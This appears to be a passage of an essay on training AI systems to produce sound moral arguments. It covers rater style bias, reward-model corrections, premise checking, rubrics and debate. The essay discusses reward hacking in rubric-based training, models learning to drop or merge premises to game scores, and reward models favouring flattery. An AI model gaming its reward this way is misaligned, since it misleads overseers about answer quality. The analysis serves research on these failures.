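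The closest test of this on moral reasoning worked in the opposite direction. In the moral Turing test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's justifications to look human by shortening them, adding typos and imitating human examples, then showed the rewrites to 77 new participants. In the most disturbing dilemmas, participants now identified the source less than 60% of the time and agreed with the AI's justifications about as often as with the human ones. The researchers think this probably shows that people's acceptance of moral judgments depends on how well the judgments are written.

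That conclusion is shaky. Participants' preference for the older model's original justifications wasn't statistically significant on its own, so there may have been little preference to remove. Length and typos also didn't consistently predict agreement across the experiments. And the rewriting may have changed the reasons, since different words distinguished the model's justifications afterwards, including "save" and "sacrificing".

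An editor can change an argument by repairing it. A model instructed to state the invalid argument about Ana clearly might add the premise that nothing has cancelled her promise. The argument would then be valid, but the new premise would be false because of Ben's phone call on Friday. Raters would be judging an argument the author never made, and training on their ratings would reward the author for the editor's work.

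Editing can also change what an argument claims. Cutting "unless there is a reason of comparable weight not to" from the plain argument saves ten words but removes a condition on the claim. "I'm not entirely sure, but" expresses only the writer's confidence, so an editor can cut it and leave the claim the same. An instruction to remove hedging would cover both phrases.

The same goes for emotional language. In the invalid argument, Ana "freely gave a frightened man her word". The word "frightened" makes us feel sorry for Ben, but it also states a fact that gives Ana a reason to go, because he will suffer more if nobody comes. The detail that Ana was standing in her own kitchen seems incidental, but it hints that nobody was pressuring her. An editor has to decide which details matter morally, which is part of what the raters are supposed to judge.

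### Subtracting the effect of length

The statistical method leaves the text alone and corrects the results. It adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, written here in log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (words in A − words in B)

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and β is the advantage that each extra word brings. Suppose that raters prefer A 70% of the time and that A is 200 words longer. The left side is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 0.003, the extra words account for 200 × 0.003 = 0.6, which leaves 0.25 for the difference in strength. Converting back,

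1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.56

so raters would prefer A only about 56% of the time if the two arguments were equally long. Most of A's lead came from its length.

A researcher can't estimate β from a single pair of arguments, because anything about A could explain its lead. The estimate requires many comparisons in which the same writers produce arguments of different lengths. The researcher then finds the strengths and the β that best fit all the choices together. Other features, such as bullet points or bold type, get their own terms.

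This method came from Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. LMSYS, the group behind the site, reported in the post *Does style matter?* (2024) that the ranking of models changed when it controlled for length and formatting. According to Arena, length had a much larger effect than formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added controls for emotional tone and emojis. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long a reply takes to load.

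The weakness is that β measures an association. Some arguments are longer because they answer an objection, and raters may prefer them for the answer. If half of the 0.6 came from better reasons, the correction should be only 0.3, which would leave 0.55 for strength and a win rate of about 63%. We can't tell from the votes which figure is right, because they are the same in both cases. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its control for emotional tone, since answers with a more positive tone may also be better.

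It is also hard to say which features count as style. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, measured nine features in three collections of votes. In one collection, richer information raised a reply's odds of winning by 88.6%, or 0.63 in log-odds. But information can also be a reason, such as what a donation achieves in an appeal for charity. Chevi and colleagues also count persuasiveness as a style, and adjusting for it would remove much of what the ratings were meant to measure. The features that mattered differed across the three collections, so a correction estimated from one group of raters may not suit another.

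Correcting for length can even favour flattering replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to posts from Cheng and colleagues' set of Reddit disputes, in which the forum had blamed the poster. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so subtracting a bonus for length would raise their relative score. With a β of 0.003 per word, the shift is only about 0.06 in log-odds, but a developer who controlled only for length wouldn't notice it.

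### Reward models that separate content from length

The last method builds the correction into the reward model. *ODIN* (2024), an early attempt, trains a reward model with two outputs that together must predict the raters' choices. Training pushes one output to track length and the other to be unrelated to it. Developers discard the length output and use the other as the reward. *ODIN* reports a better trade-off between quality scores and wordiness with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, and leaves other kinds of bias to future work.

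Two years later, those other kinds were still there. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the leaderboards. They used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model preferred a wrong answer for its style. They also tried a simple repair. For hedging, they took pairs of answers that differed only in the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and compared the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. The average difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For a new answer with activations h, they compute

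h′ = h − (p · h)p

which deletes whatever part of h lies along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). The reward model then scores h′ instead of h.

| Bias | What Fein and colleagues found | Did the repair help? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalized them | Yes |
| Hedging | Adding a hedge to the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average | Yes |
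| Position | Every model favoured some places in a list of options | In three of the five models |
| Agreement | Models preferred the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise get right | No |
| Familiar style | Rewards varied slightly with how closely a text resembled particular models' writing | Fein and colleagues judge it too complex |

Developers had trained the newer models to ignore length, and some had overcorrected and now preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. The bias towards agreement is the most worrying for moral advice. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce a model's preference for agreeing with mistaken users without also reducing its preference for agreeing with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to break a promise usually has a view already, and the reward model would still favour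 answers that agree with it.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Raising the length penalty λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average reply from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The model without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty caused both. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedges take up space and reward models favor confident answers, so a model penalized for length becomes overconfident. In a moral argument, the penalty might remove qualifications, such as clauses beginning with "unless".

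Ordinary tests can miss this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now gave shorter ones higher rewards, and in three of them the length bias was stronger than before the adjustment. The second result is the one that matters, because training compares replies to the same prompt.

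Lamparth and colleagues also prove a general version of the problem. They construct four cases in which a corrected reward model gets identical results on a fixed set of test answers. After training, the four outcomes are a clean success, an improvement with a new bias, no improvement with a new bias, and an overcorrection that makes the model worse. The cases differ only in the starting language model. Of the 30 published studies of corrections that they surveyed, none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

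They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the outputs. A developer training a system to make moral arguments could do all of this except measure correctness, so they could find out whether the arguments had become shorter and more confident, but not whether the arguments had become less sound.

### The same fallacy in plain prose

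Suppose all four methods worked perfectly on the invalid argument about Ana. It would read:

"A promise made under threat isn't binding. Nobody threatened Ana. So Ana's promise is binding, and she ought to drive Ben home."

This version is short, anonymous and plainly written, but Ben's phone call still defeats it. Style control would still have helped, because raters could no longer prefer this argument to the plain valid one for its eloquence. But a rater who didn't see the gap would have no reason to prefer either, or might prefer this one because it is shorter. A reward model trained on such choices would get no signal in favour of the valid argument.

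Raters would probably still miss the gap in the argument about Ana once the style was gone. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports a similar bias in model judges, which put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *Style Over Substance* proposed scoring accuracy and other qualities separately. This made the model judges significantly better, especially at assessing accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowd workers. A separate score for reasoning might therefore do little to help human raters notice the gap.

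## Checking moral arguments one premise at a time

Raters who score a whole argument have to judge its premises, inference and prose at once, so they can miss the gap in the argument about Ana's promise even when that argument is plainly written. A developer could instead split each argument into numbered premises and a conclusion, check whether the conclusion follows, and ask about each premise separately. Philosophers often work this way, and software can now do some of this work.

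### Singer's argument in numbered steps

Peter Singer's best-known argument is short enough to number by hand. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote while people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees destitute, and he thought richer nations could prevent most further suffering. His case runs roughly as follows:

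1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So people in rich countries ought to prevent some of this suffering and death.

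The conclusion follows, because nobody could accept all three premises and consistently deny it. But Singer wanted his readers to give money, which the conclusion doesn't mention. A reader could also prevent suffering by nursing refugees or campaigning for government aid. To reach "most people in rich countries ought to give money", the argument needs another premise, such as that giving money is the only way most of them can prevent suffering. That premise is easy to overlook and not obviously true.

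Few people dispute that starvation is bad. The claim that people in rich countries can prevent some of it is largely factual, and a fact-checker can test how much a donation achieves. Most of the controversy is about the second premise, which we call the prevention principle.

In the strong form above, the principle is very demanding. A well-paid reader would have to give up holidays, savings and a comfortable home, and could stop giving only when a further gift would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevented. Critics object that we normally regard such sacrifices as admirable but not as a duty. The essay's abstract has a weaker version, that it is wrong not to prevent suffering when we can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Under this version, a reader who thinks their child's music lessons are morally significant may keep paying for them. Giving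 What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, a summary by an organisation that encourages donations, gives the strong wording as the core of the argument. Two raters asked whether they accept "Singer's principle" could therefore be judging different claims.

The weak principle is easier to accept, but it makes the third premise harder to defend, because the argument now works only if people can prevent deaths without giving up anything morally significant. This is plausible for a small donation, or for Singer's example of someone who muddies their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but much less plausible for a tenth of a family's income.

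### What the premises guarantee

Suppose a rater estimates the probability that each premise is true. If the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, so

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(premise 1)) + (1 − P(premise 2)) + ...]

The philosopher Ernest Adams built much of his work on probability and logic around the result that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If three premises each have a probability of 0.9, their improbabilities add up to 0.3, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. With ten such premises, the sum is 1, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.

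| Number of premises | Guarantee if each has probability 0.9 | Guarantee if each has probability 0.99 | Chance that all are true, if each has 0.9 and they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

A guaranteed minimum probability of zero doesn't mean that the conclusion is probably false, since it may have other support. Ana may have to drive Ben home even if one argument for that conclusion fails.

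The guarantee would also make a poor reward. Adding the missing premise about money, also at 0.9, would lower the guarantee for Singer's argument from 0.7 to 0.6, although stating it improves the argument. A model trained on this score could learn to leave premises out. It could also join several premises with "and", so that raters gave one probability for all of them instead of one for each.

The same inequality works in reverse. Suppose someone gives each of Singer's premises a probability of 0.9, then learns that the strong principle would require them to give away most of what they own. They think there is only a 0.1 chance that this is their duty. The premises' improbabilities must add up to at least 0.9, but here they add up to only 0.3. The person has to change at least one of these probabilities, but logic doesn't determine which. They could raise the conclusion's probability to 0.7,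 or lower the prevention principle's to 0.3 and leave the rest unchanged.

Lowering confidence in the principle is sometimes the rational choice, even if it can look like an excuse. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics by saying he was surer that he had hands than of any premise they used to show he couldn't know it. The bleeding stranger in Ana's case counts against "everyone ought to keep every promise" in the same way.

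A developer therefore has to decide whether to show raters the conclusion. Some raters who see it will mark down a premise because they dislike the conclusion, as Landes and colleagues' participants may have done when they rated selfish advice lower. But hiding it would deprive raters of a good way to discover that a premise is false. Collecting ratings before and after raters see the conclusion would measure the difference, though ratings could drop sharply either because raters noticed a real flaw in the premise or because the conclusion went against their interests.

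### Finding the premises automatically

Most moral arguments don't come with numbered premises. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested whether models can find the premises. A language model extracted arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, then rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions. The researchers kept the roughly two thirds that passed expert review.

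One of their examples concerns a machine that would give us the greatest possible pleasure but cut us off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine. But refusing is rational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable apart from the pleasure they bring. So pleasure isn't the only thing valuable in itself. The premise about friendship, knowledge and achievement already contains the conclusion, and a hedonist would have no reason to grant it. A validity check wouldn't catch this, because any argument that assumes its conclusion is valid.

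Kierans and colleagues showed models either the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the conclusion and asked for the premises. Another model matched the answers to the reference version. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the reference answers that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

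A model that lists four possible conclusions, one of them right, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all of them found premises more easily than conclusions. Much of the shortfall came from the test's format. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one, or split a reference claim into two correct halves and got no credit for either. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. Five models reached 0.65 to 0.68 under the instructions that suited each one best, but picking the best result afterwards inflates these scores. Using one fixed set of instructions for all the models raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

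The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle unfamiliar arguments. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, so the models had probably learned these textbook arguments in training. The judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (κ = 0.52), and Kierans and colleagues have no human scores for comparison. They also didn't score whether the inferences were valid.

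An accurate list of premises can also leave out the fact that matters most. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) asked six models and lay people to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would need to know. 590 people then compared the answers on each of the five skills. On 12 cases from earlier studies, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, where its answer had about a 58% chance of beating a lay answer. On new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant features. Such a model could easily overlook something like Ben's phone call.

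### Proving that a conclusion follows

Singer's argument is easy to check by eye, but some moral arguments need a machine. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, or contradict themselves, that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, checked his argument in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. Its main steps are:

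1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent who acts for purposes has a right to theirs.

The step from needing something to having a right to it looks suspicious, because I can need something that nobody owes me. To express the argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined a logic of obligation with a logic for words like "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. They wrote axioms to fix the meaning of "good", "need" and "interference", and defined a right as an obligation on others not to interfere. Isabelle verifies the proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Another program found an imaginary situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which every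 axiom is true. This shows that the axioms don't contradict each other, which matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

Formalizing the argument also exposed premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. He relied on Kant's principle that "ought implies can", but the proof needed a version in which whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible. The proof also needed an account of interference and an axiom that if something is possible and necessarily good for someone, it ought to be the case. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which presents the wider framework, describes the problems that the software helped to fix as minor.

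The axiom about goodness matters more than "minor" suggests, because the argument relies heavily on it to turn my need into other people's duty. In their comments on the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first interpret the result as meaning that I ought to pursue my freedom and well-being, but two lines later they describe an obligation directed at others. The formal symbol means only that my freedom and well-being ought to exist, without specifying who must bring this about. An egoist could accept that I ought to look after myself but deny that anyone else has to help or keep out of my way. Isabelle can't detect this ambiguity, because the symbol keeps one meaning throughout the proof. The ambiguity arises when a person reads the axiom in English and decides whether to believe it.

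Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aim only to assess whether Gewirth's argument is valid, not to defend his theory. Their proof shows critics exactly which axioms they could reject. But somebody had to translate the argument into formal logic first, and a model that did this during training could make mistakes that the proof checker wouldn't detect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work, since their logic solver checked a model's encoding of each dilemma and not the story in the novel.

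### Scoring reasoning with a rubric

*MoReBench* replaces premises with a list of small checks on a model's reasoning. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, written by one expert and reviewed by another. About 39% of all the criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, and 24% concern whether it explains how they bear on one another. The rest cover clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harm. As the designers describe it, the score is

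score = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

Suppose Ana went to the concert and wants to know whether she did wrong. A rubric for replies to her gives +3 for noting that nobody had released her from her promise, +2 for considering how Ben got home, +1 for suggesting an apology and −2 for telling her that her own needs always come first. A reply that mentions the promise, suggests an apology, ignores Ben's journey and avoids the bad advice scores (3 + 1 + 2) / 8 = 0.75. A reply about the weather scores 2 / 8 = 0.25, because it also avoids the bad advice.

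The designers graded the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about integrating considerations logically. (The 48% is from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 41.5%.) The logical criteria cover whether a model justifies its trade-offs, so they don't test validity the way Isabelle does.

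Another model decides whether each criterion is met. The designers found GPT-5 the most accurate judge but used GPT-oss-120b, which was almost as accurate and about 80 times cheaper. Its lowest F1 score in any category, measured against human experts' verdicts, was 0.76.

Zhu and Lazar think low scores on such rubrics understate what models know. When they asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had, those from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the human rubrics' content. The same models' open-ended answers scored only 68% to 72%. They argue that a good answer organises the considerations that matter without listing every one, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean the model is unaware of it.

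That seems right about answers, but the percentages are weaker evidence of knowledge than they appear. Four small models, one with only three billion parameters, captured 81% to 86%, although their answers scored 54% to 58%. Either small models know nearly as much about ethics as the best models, or a long list of general considerations will match most of what a philosopher writes.

### Training a model on a rubric

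Rubrics give a developer a more detailed reward than a single rating, but a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without improving its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models on rubric scores for medical and scientific questions. During training, a verifier model decided which criteria each answer met. To evaluate the results, three stronger models from different companies applied the same criteria, and the researchers counted the verifier's decision to credit an answer as wrong only if all three disagreed with it.

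When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, the share of newly earned credit that was wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both verifiers made the same kinds in similar proportions:

| Verifier's mistake | Share of cases | How it could happen with a moral argument |
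|---|---|---|
| Accepting an answer that met part of a compound criterion | 36% | Passing a premise made of several claims because one of them is true |
| Crediting something the answer left unstated | 35% | Reading "nothing has cancelled the promise" into the invalid argument about Ana |
| Accepting a related point or a broad match of topic | 29% | Treating "promises matter" as "every promise binds" |

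The last column is an extrapolation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't study ethics.

A better verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In medicine, with GPT-oss-120b as the verifier, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training had made the answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance encouraged the model to add material, though they haven't tested that by changing the weights.

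MoReBench has a similar imbalance. Its published proportions imply that criteria with negative weights carry only about a tenth of the total weight. A model trained on it could get a lot of reward for mentioning autonomy, trust, fairness and everyone affected, and would lose little for drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

These results are limited because the stronger judges were also models and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the study for recording verifiers' mistakes without explaining what causes them. It introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a verifier so that researchers can watch a model learn to exploit them.

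### Appeal inside a premise

Instead of using a rubric, a developer could ask people how likely each premise is to be true and reward the model accordingly. But those probabilities are ratings too, so training would favour premises that sound true. "A person of integrity keeps her word" sounds wiser than "Everyone ought to keep every promise, no matter what" and is harder to deny, partly because it doesn't say what she should do in an emergency. It can prove that Ana must drive Ben home, though, only if it means something close to the stricter claim.

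Wording may affect whether a judge counts a moral criterion as met. Zhu and Lazar paired 5,181 human-written criteria with model-written ones that made the same or a closely related moral point, and had a judge apply both to the same reply. The judge counted the human-written criterion as met less often. Some pairs differed slightly in meaning, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

A word can also change its meaning between premises. Suppose a model rewrites Singer's argument with the phrase "anything important":

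"If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything important, we ought to prevent it. Affluent people can prevent deaths by giving away a tenth of their income, without sacrificing anything important. So affluent people ought to prevent those deaths."

Someone who rates the first sentence alone may take "anything important" to mean anything that matters at all, which gives the weak prevention principle. Someone who rates the second may take it to mean anything as important as a life. Both sentences then seem plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The probabilities below are invented to show the size of the problem, and they treat it as certain that the deaths are bad.

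| Meaning of "anything important" | Principle | Claim about a tenth of income | Guarantee for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that matters at all | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Anything as important as a life | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Whichever meaning suits each premise | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

On either consistent reading, the premises guarantee very little. Checking the premises separately produces the last row, because each rater chooses the reading that makes their own premise true. Showing raters the whole argument with its terms defined would help, but seeing the conclusion might change how they rate the premises.

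### How anyone could know a moral premise

Even if all raters understood a premise the same way, a developer would still need some reason to think that their ratings indicated whether it was true. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be.

In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer argues that if something seems true to us, we have some justification for believing it unless we have grounds for doubt. He thinks this applies to ethics as it does to perception, so we may believe that torturing someone for fun is wrong because it seems wrong, without deriving it from anything else. On this view, a premise rating is evidence of whether the premise is true, provided the rater understands the premise and reports how it seems to them. The developer's job is to remove grounds for doubt, such as slanted wording or a rater's stake in the answer. Huemer also argues that bias distorts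 many common intuitions, and that abstract, formal ones deserve more trust, such as the intuition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A premise score based on his view would therefore give some premises more weight than others.

Raters' intuitions conflict, though, and an average score hides this. The strong prevention principle might score 0.5 because every rater is unsure, or because half find it obvious and half find it absurd. In the second case, each rater has learned that many others disagree, which may itself be a reason for doubt.

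John Rawls described a different method, which he called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with the moral judgments we are most confident in and look for principles that would explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, we can revise either one, and we continue until they all fit together. A person who accepts the prevention principle and then sees what it demands can follow Rawls's method by weakening the principle or by keeping it and starting to give.

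On this view, a score for a premise on its own means little. A developer should instead record which premises raters still accept after seeing their consequences, including in cases the argument doesn't mention. This would quickly expose the problem with "every promise, no matter what". It would also take far longer than ticking a box, and two careful people could end up with different sets of coherent beliefs, so the score would describe what particular people accept on reflection. Coherence isn't enough for truth either, since someone could start with cruel beliefs and make them fit together.

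Sharon Street doubts that intuitions could track moral facts that hold independently of us. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not there is any fact that they ought to care. If selection had nothing to do with independent moral facts, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If selection favoured people who perceived those facts, we should expect evidence of it, but she thinks a simpler explanation of our values is that they helped our ancestors to reproduce.

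Realists reply that we can't assess the coincidence without using some moral beliefs, and that evolution also shaped abilities we trust, such as perception. Street answers that perceiving a predator accurately helps an animal survive, so selection explains why perception is reliable. She sees no similar explanation of why moral judgment would be reliable.

If Street is right, universal agreement with a premise isn't evidence of a moral fact independent of our attitudes, because shared ancestry could produce the same agreement. Her argument also casts doubt on both sides of the dispute with Singer. Evolution may explain why we feel less for distant strangers, as some entries in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's contest pointed out, but it may equally explain why suffering seems bad to us.

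Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on their own values and what follows from them, not that nothing matters. On her view, a premise score could measure whether a claim follows from what the rater already values. The score would then be informative about that rater but possibly misleading about another. Her doubt also applies to a language model used as the rater, because the model learned what sounds plausible from human writing and ratings.

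## Scoring an argument by whether it survives the strongest rebuttal

Raters who judge a premise by how true it seems can all miss the same flaw. A developer could get better ratings from the same people by letting a critic attack the argument before they rate it. A rater who would never have noticed that Ben may have released Ana from her promise can still recognise the gap when somebody points it out.

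### The lowest rating an argument keeps

The survival score of an argument is the lowest rating it keeps after any available rebuttal. To calculate it, a developer collects a pool of rebuttals, shows raters the argument with one rebuttal at a time, and takes the worst result:

survival score = lowest rating of the argument after any rebuttal in the pool

The pool includes the case of no rebuttal, so the survival score can't exceed the ordinary rating. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

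| What the raters read | Eloquent argument (nobody threatened Ana) | Plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | 80 | 60 |
| With the rebuttal "Ben could have released her, threat or no threat" | 35 | 60 |
| With the rebuttal "This band will never tour again, and Ben can take a taxi" | 70 | 55 |
| Survival score | 35 | 55 |

The eloquent argument gets higher ordinary ratings than the plain one but scores lower on surviving the strongest rebuttal. The rebuttal about releasing Ana doesn't weaken the plain argument, which already includes the premise that nobody has released her. In the charity experiments, replies to counterarguments were associated with smaller donations, if they made any difference. Training a model on survival scores would reward it for including such replies.

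Scoring an argument by its lowest rating after any rebuttal stops a developer from raising the score by adding weak objections, which would work with an average. But noise in the ratings lowers this score. If ratings of the same argument vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest rating after ten rebuttals that make no difference will be, on average, about 8 points below the true one. An argument that has faced more rebuttals would therefore tend to score lower even if it were just as good. The developer can avoid this by using one group of raters to find the most damaging rebuttal and a new group to rate the argument against it.

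### When someone answers the rebuttal

A rebuttal can itself be a bad argument, so a fair score has to allow replies to it, and replies to those replies. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out the logic of such chains in *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995). His frameworks contain only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The most cautious of his rules accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

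Suppose the pool grows in this order:

- A: Ana promised to drive Ben home, so she ought to.
- B: Ben told her not to come, because his sister is collecting him. (This attacks A.)
- C: The sister's car broke down this morning, so Ben needs the lift after all. (This attacks B.)
- D: The sister has borrowed a neighbour's car. (This attacks C.)

| Arguments in the pool | Arguments that Dung's rule accepts | Does A stand? |
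|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A, B | B | No |
| A, B, C | A, C | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | No |

A's wording is the same in every row, but whether it is accepted depends on which objection comes last. Dung compares this to an old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A developer who stops collecting objections at C would reward A, but would not if they continued to D. The simple survival score can only fall as the pool of objections grows. Dung's rule is fairer because it lets an argument recover when someone defeats the objection to it, but the next objection may reverse the verdict again.

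The framework also takes every attack as given. A rater has to decide whether a broken-down car cancels Ben's message, and may be influenced by how well the objection is written.

### Survival as evidence and survival as truth

The idea is much older than Dung. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He also insisted that we hear objections from people who believe them, since a teacher who presents them only to refute them won't give them their full force. By that standard, rebuttals that a model wrote against its own arguments would be a poor test.

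Mill treated surviving criticism as a reason to trust a belief. The philosopher Crispin Wright described how truth itself could consist in surviving criticism. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), he calls a statement superassertible if we have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. He suggests that in some subjects, truth may be nothing more than superassertibility. Comedy is a plausible case, because a joke that nobody could ever find funny, however well they understood it, isn't funny. Someone who takes the same view of ethics would say that a moral premise is true if it is superassertible, and that there is no further fact for it to match.

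A moral realist thinks a premise's truth doesn't depend on whether it survives objections. A premise could survive every objection people can think of and still be false, because we might all share a blind spot, so for the realist survival is only evidence of truth. In practice, survival is also only evidence if one follows Wright, because superassertibility concerns every objection anybody could raise, and a developer's pool contains only those raised so far.

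How strong the evidence is depends on how often unsound arguments survive as well:

odds that a survivor is sound = odds beforehand × (share of sound arguments that survive / share of unsound arguments that survive)

Suppose half the arguments in a batch are sound. If 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones survive the strongest rebuttal, a survivor has an 89% chance of being sound. If 60% of the unsound ones survive, that chance is only 57%. The score's reliability therefore depends on how well the critics write the rebuttals and how well the judges weigh them.

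### A game that pays for rebuttals

A developer can use a debate protocol to generate rebuttals instead of assembling the pool by hand. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge whose verdict sets their reward, so each has an incentive to find the most damaging rebuttal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the two-turn version, the first agent wins if it can find an argument that convinces the judge whatever the second agent replies. This amounts to setting a pass mark on the survival score.

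In an example debate about where the judge should go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections and leaves out beaches and prices, because a good player attacks the opponent's weakest point.

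Scoring arguments this way lets a judge settle questions too large to check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a trillion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 40 steps they disagree about one number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players, a judge of limited ability can decide a far larger class of problems this way than by checking one adviser's answer.

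Whether debate works with people depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's experiment used no language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge program, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% after a debate.

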